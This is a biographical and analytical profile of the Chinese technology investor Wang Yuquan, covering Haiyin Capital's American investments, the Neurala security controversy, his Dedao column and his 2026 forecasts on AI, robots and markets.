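# Wang Yuquan (王煜全): technology investor, Dedao columnist and commentator on AI

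## From consulting to venture capital: Haiyin Capital and its American investments

Wang Yuquan (王煜全) is a Chinese technology investor and commentator. He is the founding partner of Haiyin Capital (海银资本), a venture capital firm in Beijing, and explains technology trends to a large paying audience, mainly through Qianshao (前哨, "outpost"), his column on the audio-course app Dedao (得到). In October 2026 he called on Chinese companies to stop releasing AI models that anyone can download. In DoNews' *对话王煜全* ("In conversation with Wang Yuquan"), an interview by the Chinese outlet Xiaguangshe, he said that once abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview spread through open release, it would be as if everyone had a nuclear bomb. Mythos's American developer, Anthropic, had restricted the model to selected organisations that April because of its hacking ability.

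Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for part ownership, in the hope that a few large successes will pay for many failures. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and work with language. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision.

An open-weight model is one whose trained files anyone can download and run; Chinese sources usually call it "open source" (开源). Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, explained the difference by comparing models to restaurant meals. In its analogy, a closed model is like a good meal that diners have to come back for, while an open one also lets them take the ingredients home, change the recipe and even sell the improved dish.

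### Consulting and the founding of the firm

Wang worked in consulting before he became an investor. According to the Bush China Foundation's *Yuquan Wang*, a profile written for an event and the fullest account of his career, he founded Consultech in 1995, and the American advertising company Omnicom Group later bought it. In 1998 he founded the Chinese subsidiary of Frost & Sullivan, a global consulting company, and he remained its chief consultant in China after he turned to investing. He founded Haiyin Capital in 2008. Innovation Map, a Haiyin subsidiary with Wang as chairman, was founded in 2016.

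Other sources support some of this. In *How Haiyin Capital is bridging the divide between U.S. tech startups*, a Fortune article that draws on an interview with Wang, Fehrenbacher (2015) wrote that Wang had teamed up with Frost & Sullivan early in his career, but gave no year. The Green Impact Academy, a programme where he is a mentor, lists him as chief consultant in its profile *WANG Yu-Quan*. Fundable's start-up database entry, *Haiyin Capital*, also gives the year 2008. The foundation is the only source for Consultech and its sale, the year 1998 and Innovation Map.

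Fehrenbacher added that Wang, as a consultant, helped China Mobile grow from almost nothing into a giant, though it is unclear how much his work contributed. She also wrote that he began investing about a decade before 2015, which would be about three years before Haiyin existed. He may have started with his own money, or the decade may be a round number.

Innovation Map sells clients information about new technology, along with what the foundation calls industrial coordination services. The foundation also said Wang's podcast, *260 Lectures on Global Innovation*, had more than 100,000 paying users, including entrepreneurs, investors and industrialists. American start-ups would want to meet such people in China, so the audience was probably useful to the fund as well.

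### What Haiyin offers a start-up

Wang told Fehrenbacher that many young American companies can make very complicated products but have trouble reaching mass production. A company that is still doing research has a low valuation, so it can't raise the large sums it needs to build a factory. Without the factory, it never reaches the global market that would justify a higher valuation. He called this "a chicken-and-egg problem".

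By May 2015 Haiyin had finished investing its $50 million third fund, mostly in American technology companies. It usually took a small stake in each company for a few million dollars, which is too little to build a factory. The firm mainly offers introductions, first to Chinese manufacturers who can work out how to make the product cheaply, then to Chinese customers, and then to Chinese investors with more money for the next round. If production grows, the company becomes more valuable, and so does Haiyin's stake.

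The month Fehrenbacher wrote about Haiyin, the firm was bringing entrepreneurs from about ten companies to China for a week. They would start in Beijing and travel through the manufacturing regions around Hangzhou and Guangzhou to meet businessmen and local officials, and some would give talks to Haiyin's network. Wang called the idea "building block innovation" in English and 积木式创新 (modular innovation) in Chinese, and he wrote a book about it with the Peking University economist Xue Zhaofeng.

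An introduction could help some companies on the trip much more than others. LightSail Energy, a Californian company that wanted to store energy as compressed air, had had very little contact with China. Its chief executive, Steve Crane, was looking for manufacturing partners, customers and investors there, and thought China might become the company's biggest market. 1366 Technologies, a solar company near Boston, already had a sales office in Shanghai and was running trials with Chinese customers. If 1366 had later done well in China, it would have been hard to tell what Haiyin had contributed.

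Wang described the purpose somewhat differently at home. *China Bets On Sensitive U.S. Start-Ups, Worrying The Pentagon*, a March 2017 New York Times article by Perlez and Mozur, quoted an interview he had given to Chinese media, in which he said the firm tried to get "a portion of research and development moved back to China" so that the country would not remain only a low-end manufacturer. In the Fortune version, Americans invent and Chinese partners manufacture. The two accounts aren't strictly at odds, since getting a product ready for a factory involves a good deal of research, and it makes sense to do that research near the factory. But an American official reading the interview would have had reason to ask which research Wang meant.

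### The portfolio

No complete public list of Haiyin's investments seems to exist, and the databases disagree. Fundable lists three investments, while TeaserClub's *Haiyin Capital* lists 27 transactions between 2013 and 2019, twelve of them in 2015. Fehrenbacher's article confirms four of the companies on TeaserClub's list (LightSail, 1366, the private spaceflight company XCOR Aerospace and the start-up investing site AngelList), so that list is worth using with care.

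Most of the American entries are companies developing ambitious hardware that would be difficult to manufacture, which fits Wang's argument. Terrafugia was developing a flying car, MC10 made medical sensors that bend with the skin, and BrainPort built a device that lets blind people perceive shapes through patterns of electrical stimulation on the tongue. The list also includes a jetpack company from New Zealand. Haiyin invested in AI early, joining a 2013 round for Xiaoi Robot, a Shanghai company that makes conversational software, and a 2015 round for Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanlike robot Sophia.

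Some of these companies got further than others, and not always by the route Wang had described. 1366 had a way of making silicon wafers for solar cells directly from molten silicon. It was still raising money in 2019, and Haiyin took part again. Whatever came of the Chinese trials, the manufacturing partners listed in its TeaserClub entry are Hanwha Q Cells, part of a South Korean group, and that company's Malaysian subsidiary. Soft Robotics, which Haiyin backed in 2015 and again in 2018, later changed its name to Oxipital AI and now sells machine vision to food processors and other manufacturers.

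### Neurala

Haiyin came to Washington's attention through its investment in Neurala, a Boston software company. The investment fits the manufacturing argument badly, because Neurala had nothing for a Chinese factory to build. Its software let machines navigate, recognise and track objects, and avoid obstacles. China could still offer customers. Neurala wanted its software in drones, cars and toys, and a single Chinese company, DJI, had 70 per cent of the market for commercial and recreational drones, according to Ray (2017) in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*.

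The difficulty was the software's origin. Holley noted in *Artificial Intelligence Startup Neurala Lands $13.7M in Funding* that Neurala had first developed it for NASA and the US Air Force. Ray listed contracts with both as of 2014, and a $250,000 NASA grant in October 2015 to commercialise the technology for ground vehicles and drones.

Official interest brought in little money. Neurala's chief executive, Max Versace, told Perlez and Mozur that at one meeting the company had a ground drone from an ordinary electronics shop recognise the Secretary of the Air Force, Deborah Lee James, and follow her around. He said she called the technology awesome and said the Air Force should put it everywhere, but "no one followed up." He found Chinese investors quicker to decide and more willing to take risks.

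Haiyin invested in June 2016. Ray told the Commission that the firm had put in $1.2 million. Versace said that $1.2 million was the whole round and that Haiyin made a minority investment in it, but he did not disclose the amount. Versace was in the better position to know, so $1.2 million is best read as the most Haiyin could have invested.

Perlez and Mozur also reported that Haiyin had the backing of Everbright Group, a Chinese state-run company. They cited a statement from an Everbright subsidiary, which is good evidence of a connection. They gave no figure for the backing and did not show whether Everbright had a say in what Haiyin bought. Haiyin did not respond to their request for comment.

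The warning about the deal appeared in October 2016 in *China’s Industrial and Military Robotics Development*, a study that the research firm Defense Group Inc. prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Ray, the study's lead author, repeated the argument before the Commission on 16 March 2017 and named two risks. First, access to Neurala's source code, the program text from which others could copy or adapt the product, could help the Chinese military, because military drones also have to navigate, track and avoid obstacles. Second, even without a leak, American agencies might avoid Neurala if they became unsure whether it was safe to buy from, and the public money already spent on the company would be wasted.

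Ray based his case on what the software could do and who might want it. He offered no evidence that anyone had transferred any code, and his wording was conditional throughout. He granted that Chinese investors in robotics might only be looking for good investments, but said China's industrial plans made the purchases look more targeted.

Versace replied that the company had taken pains to keep its source code and other important technical information from the investor. If true, that answers most of the first worry, but it is the company's own assurance. Perlez and Mozur also pointed to less direct channels, since an investor can push a start-up towards particular partners, licences or hires, and may get to see its offices. The assurance would ease the second worry only if a buyer at the Air Force believed it.

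Private American investors were not deterred. PYMNTS's *Chinese Investment In Neurala, Others, Worries US* mentions a $14 million round led by the American firm Pelion Venture Partners in January 2017, three months after the Defense Group study. Holley, working from a regulatory filing, put the new money at $13.7 million. We can't tell from either figure whether government customers stayed away, which is what Ray had asked about.

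### The Pentagon's concern

PYMNTS wrote that one investor in Neurala had reportedly put the Pentagon on "red alert", which goes further than the Times article it was summarising. Perlez and Mozur wrote about two separate documents, a Defense Group study that singled out Neurala and a Pentagon white paper that covered Chinese investment in American start-ups as a whole. The white paper reached senior members of the Trump administration the week the article appeared. Perlez and Mozur learned its conclusions from three unnamed people who knew the contents, and nothing in their account of it concerns Haiyin in particular.

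The white paper was released in March 2018 as *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*. In it, Brown and Singh (2018) calculated that Chinese investors took part in a record 10 to 16 per cent of all venture deals between 2015 and 2017. According to MacroPolo (2018), the paper was already having an effect before its release. Its warning about Chinese money came from the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, an office that the Pentagon had set up in 2015 to get money to promising start-ups, so that companies like Neurala would not need Chinese investors.

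Part of the worry, critics told Perlez and Mozur, was that smaller deals fell outside the scope of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government body that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies. Haiyin's deals were of this kind, usually a few million dollars for a minority stake. They were also a very small part of Chinese investment in American start-ups, which the research firm CB Insights put at $9.9 billion in 2015. Haiyin's entire third fund would have been about half of one per cent of that.

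Perlez and Mozur wrote that nobody had accused the start-ups or their Chinese investors of wrongdoing. A year later, NPR spoke to Lysenko, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, for a story available from WHYY as *China makes a big play in Silicon Valley*. Lysenko knew of no "smoking gun" case in which Chinese venture capital had been used to plunder sensitive American technology with malicious intent, but found the concern understandable because the same algorithms can be used in a phone or a weapon. The absence of a known case is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neither start-ups nor their backers have to disclose their deals.

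Defenders of the investments also argued that American export controls applied regardless of who owned the shares. Haiyin's stake in XCOR Aerospace is a fair test of that argument. XCOR built spacecraft and engines in Mojave, California, and had worked with NASA. Perlez and Mozur dated the investment to May 2015, and Defense News (2017) also reported it. The deal database StartupIntros lists a $5 million round led by Wang on 26 May 2015. In his interview with Chinese media, Wang conceded that export controls can make it hard to get space technology into China. Haiyin could still earn a return on its XCOR stake, but American law could block production in China, which was supposed to set Haiyin apart from other investors.

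TeaserClub lists no Haiyin deals in 2017 and five over the next two years. Three were further rounds for American companies that Haiyin already partly owned: MC10, Soft Robotics and 1366. The two new companies were Chinese, the service-robot maker Yunji Technology and the Beijing medical AI company Wisdom Reputation. The list may have gaps, and funds ordinarily slow down once they have invested their money. If the list is roughly right, the last American start-ups that Haiyin backed for the first time were Neurala and the camera company Lytro, both in 2016.

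## The Qianshao column, the books and the path to AI commentary

Wang was setting up Innovation Map in 2016, the year Haiyin made its last new American investments. "Paid knowledge" (知识付费), lessons and columns that people buy from a named expert, usually on their phones, was then taking off in China. Vinogrodskaya's *"Paid Knowledge Apps" and the Coherence of China's Online Intellectual Landscape* attributes the apps' popularity partly to how much of the Chinese internet runs on phones and to scholars' presence in the media.

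### What Dedao sells

Wang's Qianshao column appears on Dedao, an app whose name means "to get it". Dedao sells columns, audio, e-books and live seminars. Its founder, Luo Zhenyu, also created an online talk show called *Logical Thinking*. According to getAbstract's summary of an article about Dedao, Luo launched the app in November 2015, and it had 5.58 million users within 16 months. It had sold more than 1.44 million subscriptions by the time of the article. According to the article, higher incomes and mobile payment had helped, but social changes, such as the internet breaking up people's time, mattered more.

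*The price of knowledge* (Xing, 2017), a China Daily article, gave the usual price of a column as 199 yuan ($29) a year. RADII's *“Paid Knowledge” App iGet Shows Another Side of the Chinese Internet* also put a course at about $30 a year (iGet is Dedao's English name). A popular author could make a lot of money at that price. The investor Li Xiaolai's newsletter on financial freedom took in 30 million yuan in under a year.

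| Author | Subject | Paying subscribers | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Zhaofeng | Economics | More than 200,000 | Not given | RADII |
| Li Xiaolai | Personal finance | More than 150,000 | 3 May 2017 | China Daily |
| Wang Yuquan | Technology and innovation | More than 100,000 | About 2018 | Bush China Foundation |
| Luo Yonghao | Building a start-up | More than 30,000 | May 2017 | Xing |
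| Zhang Xiaoyu | Histories of large companies | More than 8,000 | 2017, within a month of launch | Xing |

Wang's audience figure of 100,000 is for *260 Lectures on Global Innovation* (全球创新260讲). The date is an estimate, based on the Bush China Foundation profile's description of what Haiyin had done "in the past decade" and Wang's founding of the firm in 2008. The number of lectures suggests one every weekday for a year. An audience of that size would rank him high among Dedao's authors, though below its stars, but the figure comes from an event profile and probably originated with Wang or his staff.

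If the lectures sold at the usual Dedao price, 100,000 buyers would have paid about 20 million yuan ($2.9 million) before Dedao's share. Venture firms typically charge their investors about 2 per cent a year, which would be $1 million on Haiyin's $50 million third fund. On those assumptions, the lectures could have earned Wang at least as much as managing the fund did.

### Modular innovation

Wang wrote his book on modular innovation with the economist Xue Zhaofeng, the most popular author in the table, whom Dedao once advertised on the Nasdaq screen near Times Square. The Green Impact Academy gives the book's English title as *Modulized Innovation*. The book is about Wang's idea that several specialists can create a new product by each supplying one part, instead of one company doing everything.

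The solar company 1366 Technologies, in which Haiyin invested, shows how this might work. A solar cell starts as a wafer, a thin slice of silicon. Manufacturers usually saw wafers from a solid block and lose much of the silicon as dust. 1366's molten-silicon process was meant to avoid that loss. To sell wafers on its own, the company would have had to raise money for a factory, learn to run it and find buyers. In the modular version, it concentrates on the process, and a company that already makes solar cells supplies the factory and the customers. The start-up reaches mass production sooner and with less money, and the manufacturer gets a new technology without having to invent it.

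By this argument, China can move up from low-end manufacturing without first matching American laboratories. If China has the most capable factories, they will manufacture many foreign inventions. Chinese engineers will learn how the products work by solving the problems of making them, and some research may then move closer to the factories, as Wang told Chinese media he wanted.

The weakness is that a start-up able to work with a Chinese manufacturer can usually work with one from another country. 1366's listed manufacturing partners belonged to a South Korean group. That supports the general idea of modular innovation but counts against the prediction for China, though it is only one company. Governments can also block such partnerships, as American export controls threatened to do with XCOR's space technology.

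Software is a harder case, since an AI program can go from the laboratory to millions of users without passing through a factory. Haiyin had already met this problem with Neurala. To have a role in AI like the one Wang had given it in hardware, China would have to contribute something other than manufacturing. In his October 2026 interview with DoNews, Wang said that China's advantage was in applications, and that the winners of a technological revolution are often not the companies with the best technology. This reasoning resembles that of modular innovation, in which one party invents something and another may benefit more from it.

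### AI in Wang's work before 2026

Haiyin's investments are the strongest evidence of when Wang became interested in AI. The firm backed Xiaoi Robot's conversational software in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. By about 2018, the Bush China Foundation had listed AI first among Haiyin's recent areas of special focus, ahead of robotics, electronics and aerospace. The Green Impact Academy listed it third, after new energy and new finance. Wang therefore had an established interest in AI before the boom in large language models, though it was one of several.

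Wang has described his record as more focused than that. In the DoNews interview, Vivi, the founder of Xiaguangshe, asked him whether anything about AI's development had surprised him. He began with something he thought he had got right. He said he had been saying for years that the core of the future was "intelligent services" (智能服务), which have to be like a person. He did not say when he had first used the phrase.

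The profile from about 2018 describes Haiyin's focus differently, as technology, smart hardware and bringing traditional industries into the internet age. The portfolio fits his account somewhat better, since by 2019 it included the service-robot maker Yunji as well as Xiaoi, so an early interest in automating services is plausible even if the phrase came later. But the portfolio also included a flying car and a jetpack, and in hindsight it could support several other themes.

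His forecast for the chipmaker Nvidia is easier to check. Wang recalled saying, just after the company's market value passed $4 trillion, that it could pass $6 trillion within three years. Nvidia first reached $4 trillion in July 2025, so the forecast runs until about July 2028. In October 2026 he put the company's value above $5 trillion and considered it almost certain to pass $6 trillion within a year.

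The forecast was on course, but it was less daring than it sounds. Growing from $4 trillion to $6 trillion in three years takes about 14.5 per cent a year, and American shares have returned roughly 10 per cent a year over the long run. Wang thought it remarkable because of Nvidia's size. He said Walmart and IBM could not have grown by another half in two years when they were the leading companies. He was also recalling the forecast after much of the rise had happened, so his account is weaker evidence than a recording or column from the time.

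### An investor who sells forecasts

Wang has a financial interest in whether people believe what he says about technology. A venture investor makes money when somebody later pays more for the shares, and Wang's audience includes industrialists and other investors. A lecture on the future of service robots might bring Yunji a customer, or an investor for its next round, even if it didn't mention Yunji. Innovation Map's clients also have more reason to buy its information if they expect great changes.

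His approach to investing adds to the conflict. He told Vivi that he had never agreed with value investing, which means buying shares that look cheap for what a company is worth now. In fast-growing technology, he said, he looks at what a company will be worth in the future. That future value depends partly on what other buyers believe, and Wang earns part of his living telling them what to expect.

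None of this shows that he has talked up a company he owned. At least one of his opinions seems to go against his interests. In October 2026 he said embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine, was overvalued, although Haiyin had invested in two robot makers, Yunji and Hanson Robotics. This is somewhat reassuring, but Haiyin may have sold its shares by then, and Yunji's business may not need the advances that Wang doubts will come soon.

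Wang also learns things from investing that a commentator without a fund would find hard to learn, because founders looking for money have to discuss problems that they would leave out of a press release. His account of why American start-ups get stuck before mass production is specific enough to suggest that he had watched it happen. He also has something to lose if he is wrong, although a fund manager mostly invests other people's money. Listeners could weigh his advice better if they knew what Haiyin owned when he gave it, but that is difficult to find out without a complete public list of its investments.

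Critics of paid knowledge also complain that customers may not learn much. Sixth Tone published a commentary on "Luo Zhenyu's Scam", a widely shared article by a social media writer using the pseudonym Shi Yi. Shi argued that the business sells an illusion of knowledge to people who dislike reading but enjoy being thought well-read. The commentary found no evidence that Luo was scamming anyone in the legal sense. Shi was criticizing Luo, Dedao's founder, not Wang, but the criticism could apply to any of the app's authors.

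Dedao's numbers support it a little. Only 450,000 of the 5.58 million users, about 8 per cent, were active on a given day. But many of the others may never have bought anything, and a paying customer can learn from a course without opening it every day. Wang's 100,000 is a count of people who paid, and is little evidence of how many finished the lectures or used anything in them. His listeners can at least check later whether his forecasts came true. This is easy for the Nvidia forecast, which had a figure and a deadline, but hardly possible for the one about "intelligent services".

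## What Wang expects of AI technology, the market and Chinese competition

In October 2026 Wang made new forecasts, several with figures and dates. He made them in the conversation with Vivi, whose outlet, Xiaguangshe (霞光社), covers Chinese companies expanding abroad. Xiaguangshe published the first part on 12 October. Wang returned to some of these subjects on 26 November, in a speech at a Shenzhen conference that Xiaguangshe helped organise. He also announced a year-end talk called "三体人" ("three-body people"), about AI becoming a third part of each person, after the body and the social role.

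### Language models and behaviour

Wang thinks the market overrates large language models. In the DoNews interview he compared them to parrots, which say correct things without understanding them. To understand a remark, a listener has to know who is speaking, what they want, what the two have said to each other before and what culture they share. People leave out most of this context, as Wang called it, because the other person already knows it, so a system that learns only from language never picks it up.

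His alternative is a "large behaviour model" (大行为模型), which would learn from what people do as well as what they write. Phones would supply the data, since they record far more of a person's day than web pages do. He gave the example of waiters, who are good at their job because they can read a customer's mood rather than because they can carry plates. The idea is still more a research direction than a design, as Wang did not explain what such a model would predict or how to tell whether it worked.

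Part of the gap may close without a new kind of model. Zhu Xiaohu, a Chinese investor who backed the ride-hailing company Didi, told Tencent News in September 2026 that large companies would win the market for office agents because they already hold the context: who works with whom, old chats and company documents. WorkBuddy, an agent that runs on Tencent's workplace chat app, can draw on all three. A language model that can look these up has much of what Wang says it lacks, at least at work, though his argument is stronger for things that nobody writes down.

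The AI researcher Yann LeCun also regards language models as transitional, according to DoNews, but he would replace them with world models, which predict how physical surroundings change. A world model might foresee a child running into the road, but it would be less useful for understanding a customer's mood. Agreeing with LeCun that language models are transitional is therefore no reason to expect the successor Wang predicts.

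Wang also told Vivi that AI's so-called innovation was still mostly summary. Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because an open problem has no earlier proof to summarise. On 6 October 2026, six days before the interview appeared, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. It says that telling puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than a few is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post from that month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

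Wang may have spoken to Vivi before that proof came out, but there was earlier evidence. Aaronson wrote in August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. The computer scientist Henry Yuen (2026) recalled in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had worked on one of them, a problem about quantum games, for a couple of years in graduate school. Yuen would have been well placed to find the answer if it had only required summarising the literature.

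A narrower version of Wang's claim may still hold, because by innovation he meant the appearance of a new idea, such as "intelligent services", and people posed these mathematical problems. But "mostly summary" is a poor description of the answers to them.

In the second part of the interview, Wang said AI was still only "language intelligence", not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people across most kinds of mental work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had written in September that AGI had arrived, although a few months earlier he had described AI as better software, according to a column on TMTPost. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the two men's disagreement is largely about what the term means.

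### Robots

At robot shows, Wang ignores the somersaults and judges the robots by how they fold clothes, because cloth changes shape as soon as a hand touches it and the robot has to understand what it is holding. In 2026 the robots were still folding T-shirts, as they had two years earlier. T-shirts are easy because they are thick and have only two short sleeves. He said Unitree, a leading Chinese maker of humanoid robots, kept improving its machines' movement when their weakness was the brain, and joked that this made them zombies.

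He expects robots with narrow jobs to succeed first. A robot arm can make coffee, or move parcels day and night. If a worker has five tasks and the arm takes over four, the employer doesn't need a machine that can do everything. He thinks general humanoids still don't have even a theory behind them. In the long run, he expects robots of many shapes to share the same software. He argued that evolution usually produces specialised tools, such as a crab's pincers, and that the all-purpose human hand is an exception.

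His example of an unglamorous robot with a real market came from Yunji, one of the robot makers Haiyin had backed. The published text of the second part doesn't mention the investment.

The humanoid makers are more hopeful. DoNews' *2026中国十大年度AI人物* (2026) quoted Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, as expecting a "ChatGPT moment" for robots in two to three years at the earliest. He has defined it as the point at which a robot can complete 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar settings from spoken instructions alone. Wang He of Galbot, another robot company, expects the moment by the end of 2028. Both men's companies sell robots, but their forecasts can at least be tested. Unitree had produced 11,000 of its H1 humanoids by May 2026, which is good evidence that it can manufacture them, but Wang Yuquan never disputed that.

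Zhu agrees with Wang about the valuations. He counted nearly 200 humanoid companies with tiny differences and few real orders, and told Tencent News that Unitree's valuation of 400 billion yuan was far too high. He also admitted that the bubble had grown larger than he expected and that he had sold a little early.

### No bubble until 2029

Wang does not think AI as a whole is in a bubble yet. His main evidence in the DoNews interview was that the largest American technology companies were all investing more, including Google, even though its cash flow had turned negative. He argued that the people closest to the technology see it most clearly, and that they are putting their own money in.

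*SuperAI 2026* (2026), a set of notes on conference talks, records the analyst Benedict Evans's figure of about $700 billion in spending by four companies in 2026, up from about $400 billion in 2025. But companies also spend heavily during a bubble. Each may fear falling behind more than wasting money, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence. Zhu, who also sees no bubble in the industry, put the market for AI programming in the narrow sense at $200–300 billion, too little to support $1 trillion a year of investment. The case for spending on that scale therefore depends on uses beyond programming.

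Wang sees a danger of a market crash around 2029. By then, he expects other industries to have learned how to use AI from AI software, AI programming and self-driving, and to be rushing to copy them. But a company that knows what to do with AI still needs time to make a profit from it. If investors expect the profits at once, shares will fall when growth disappoints, even though the technology works. The argument is sensible, and it explains why a crash might come just when AI looks most useful. It does not explain why the crash should come in 2029 rather than, say, 2027 or 2032, because the date rests on Wang's guess about when those three industries will mature.

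His figures for self-driving don't work as stated. He said it would take 20 years to reach a billion users even with growth doubling. If the number of users doubled every year, it would grow about a million times in 20 years, so the industry would have to start from fewer than 1,000 people. In spring 2025 the American company Waymo alone was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. A million users would become a billion in ten years if the number doubled annually, or in 20 years if it grew by about 41 per cent a year.

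Wang may have meant that the growth rate had doubled, perhaps from 20 to 40 per cent, which would make his figure about right. Yearly doubling is unlikely to last, because companies have to build the cars and get permission to run them in each city. His wider point holds even if the growth takes ten years, provided investors are already paying for a billion passengers.

### What could magnify a fall

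Wang named three things that could make the fall worse. He said the American market had started moving towards round-the-clock trading on weekdays, and he thinks it will probably trade through weekends too by 2028 or 2029. Investors would lose the nightly pause in which they can change their minds. Programs would then do nearly all the trading, and because their methods tend to converge, they would buy and sell at the same time.

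The trading programs have a precedent in August 2007, when many quantitative funds with similar holdings lost heavily within a few days as they sold the same shares. The American market halts trading automatically after very large falls. Regulators designed these halts for regular trading hours, so a market that never closes would probably need new ones.

The third is stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed price, usually a dollar. Wang expects about $1 trillion of them by around 2029. This is plausible, since roughly $300 billion existed in late 2025 and growth of about 35 per cent a year would be enough. He accepted that $1 trillion looks small next to an American stock market of $30–40 trillion. But stablecoins move more easily than most assets, so he multiplied by 10 and treated them as the equivalent of $10 trillion entering the market. That is 25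 to 33 per cent of the market's size, up from about 3 per cent.

He gave no source for the 10, and he seems to confuse how much money there is with how often people spend it. If each coin changes hands ten times in a year, $1 trillion of coins can pay for $10 trillion of purchases. But there is still only $1 trillion to spend at any moment, because every buyer hands the coins to a seller. Shares also change hands many times, so a fair comparison would have to multiply both the coins and the shares. Many of the coins will also be in use for payments or cryptocurrency trading, and may never be spent on shares.

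Wang also understated the size of the stock market. American listed companies were worth more than $60 trillion at the end of 2024. $1 trillion is less than 2 per cent of that, and even the multiplied figure is at most about 17 per cent. Stablecoins could still speed up a panic, because prices depend on the people trading that day, not on everyone who owns shares. But estimating the effect would require knowing how much stablecoin money would move in and out of shares, and Wang gave no figure for that.

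He expects the damage to be uneven. He thinks computing centres should survive a few bad months if they haven't borrowed heavily. He expects Nvidia's share price to fall sharply but its business to be unharmed, as he says happened to Cisco, the network equipment maker, after 2000. But Cisco had to write off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001, so the example is less comforting than he suggests. Wang worries most about memory makers such as South Korea's SK Hynix, because Nvidia can stop ordering and leave them with the loss. He thought an American company might even buy SK Hynix.

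Zhu said the opposite about memory. He thought buyers would take everything the factories could make, and he expected demand for AI hardware to at least triple in 2027. Investors seemed to share his confidence that summer. The Chinese memory maker CXMT listed on 27 July and was worth more than 4 trillion yuan four days later, according to the business publication Huashang Taolue. Zhu and Wang could both be right, because Zhu was talking about the next year or so and Wang about 2029, and a shortage now leads companies to build too many factories.

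### The November speech

In Shenzhen, Wang told his audience to expect repeated market falls before 2029, each followed by a recovery. According to Xiaguangshe's transcript, he said Nvidia lost more than $1 trillion in value when Huang left the company, then regained it when he came back 11 days later. Wang compared the period to the late 1990s, when the Nasdaq index fell sharply several times before peaking in March 2000. The comparison is fair for 1998, when the index dropped by about 30 per cent and then passed its old high before the end of the year.

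He said this pattern was dangerous because people learn that falls don't matter. He also told the same audience not to worry about falls for the next three years, because prices would certainly recover. Listeners who follow that advice need to know when to stop, and Wang said he could not guarantee that the crash would come in 2029. If enough investors expected a crash that year, they would try to sell earlier and bring it forward.

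Wang also made a bet on Anthropic. He said it had listed at $1.5 trillion, below the expected $2 trillion, because its $900 billion of investment commitments made buyers nervous. By its next results, he said, its value might approach or pass $2 trillion, a rise of about a third. The forecast is hedged, but it has a figure and a deadline. It is also short-term, and he says he is bad at those forecasts. Earlier in the speech, he said a friend had tallied his past predictions and found him unreliable about tomorrow but mostly right about three years ahead.

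Zhu would probably disagree. In September he said that valuations above a trillion were "definitely" a bubble and that Anthropic could not keep gross margins of 60 or 70 per cent, since customers can move to a cheaper model overnight. Wang argues that fast enough growth justifies almost any price. They disagree about whether Anthropic's customers will stay, which should become clear from its revenue sooner than from its share price. Zhu expects the bubble to burst when revenue growth slows, a general warning sign that is also easier to use than a date.

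### America for business, China for consumers

Wang told Vivi that China and the United States have so far built much the same things, large models and computing centres, except that China released its models openly. He expects American companies to stay with large models and sell mainly to businesses, treating agents as a way to make money from the models. He expects Chinese companies to build agents for consumers, mostly on phones. He thinks the Chinese approach has better prospects because, he says, the market for behaviour is 100 times larger than the market for content, a figure he did not explain.

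The split isn't very visible yet. Chinese companies are still building large models. DoNews' *取次硅谷懒回顾，半缘DeepSeek半缘Kimi* described the American reaction in July 2026 to Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Chinese technology companies are also competing in office software, which is a business market. But Zhu supports the consumer half of the forecast. He said Chinese companies make nearly all the consumer AI applications on the world market, and that American venture investors had not backed such applications for years.

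Phones give Chinese companies less of an advantage than Wang suggests. He said America had always been strong on the internet and weak on phones, but nearly all smartphones outside China run Apple's or Google's operating system, including most Chinese-made ones. Apple and Google can therefore limit what a Chinese agent records about its user and what it does in other apps. A Chinese company can reach people abroad through a popular app, as TikTok did, but TikTok mainly records what they do inside TikTok, and Wang's behaviour model would need much more data than that.

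Chinese companies also need enough chips. Wang believes Huawei's work with model developers such as DeepSeek has basically solved this. Figures from the research firm IDC, reported by Huashang Taolue, partly support him. Nvidia's share of AI accelerators shipped in China fell from about 55 per cent in 2025 to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose to 28 per cent. But a Huawei chairman said the company was selling everything it could make, and Zhu said a shortage of computing power had forced DeepSeek to raise its prices. Even if China no longer depends on Nvidia, it may have too little computing capacity to serve most of the world.

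### Seventy per cent of which market?

In the interview's best-known forecast, Wang said it was possible that China would take 70 per cent of the AI market outside the United States, and the United States 30 per cent. Xiaguangshe kept the word "possible" in its headline but left out the limit to markets outside the United States, so the forecast seemed to cover the whole world.

The limit makes China's share of the world market much smaller. If the United States made up half of that market and American companies kept all of it, China would have 70 per cent of the other half, or 35 per cent of the total. If the United States made up only a third, China would have about 47 per cent.

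Wang gave no calculation. The market outside the United States includes China, unless he meant to exclude it. If China made up 40 per cent of that market and Chinese companies held all of their home market, they would need only half of the rest to reach 70 per cent. He also didn't say whether he meant users or revenue. If Chinese companies had 70 per cent of the usage but charged half as much as their American rivals, they would earn about 54 per cent of the revenue. A 70:30 split also leaves no share for companies from elsewhere, such as Europe or Korea.

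His reasons are easier to assess than the number. He said that Chinese companies have low costs and many industries to practise in, and that most countries outside the United States are open to them. He argued that they have survived fierce competition at home, so their main rival abroad will often be another Chinese company. Chinese students and emigrants can help them get started even in small countries. In November he told an audience of Chinese exporters, who had reason to welcome the forecast, that at least half of the giant companies founded over the next 10 to 15 years might be Chinese.

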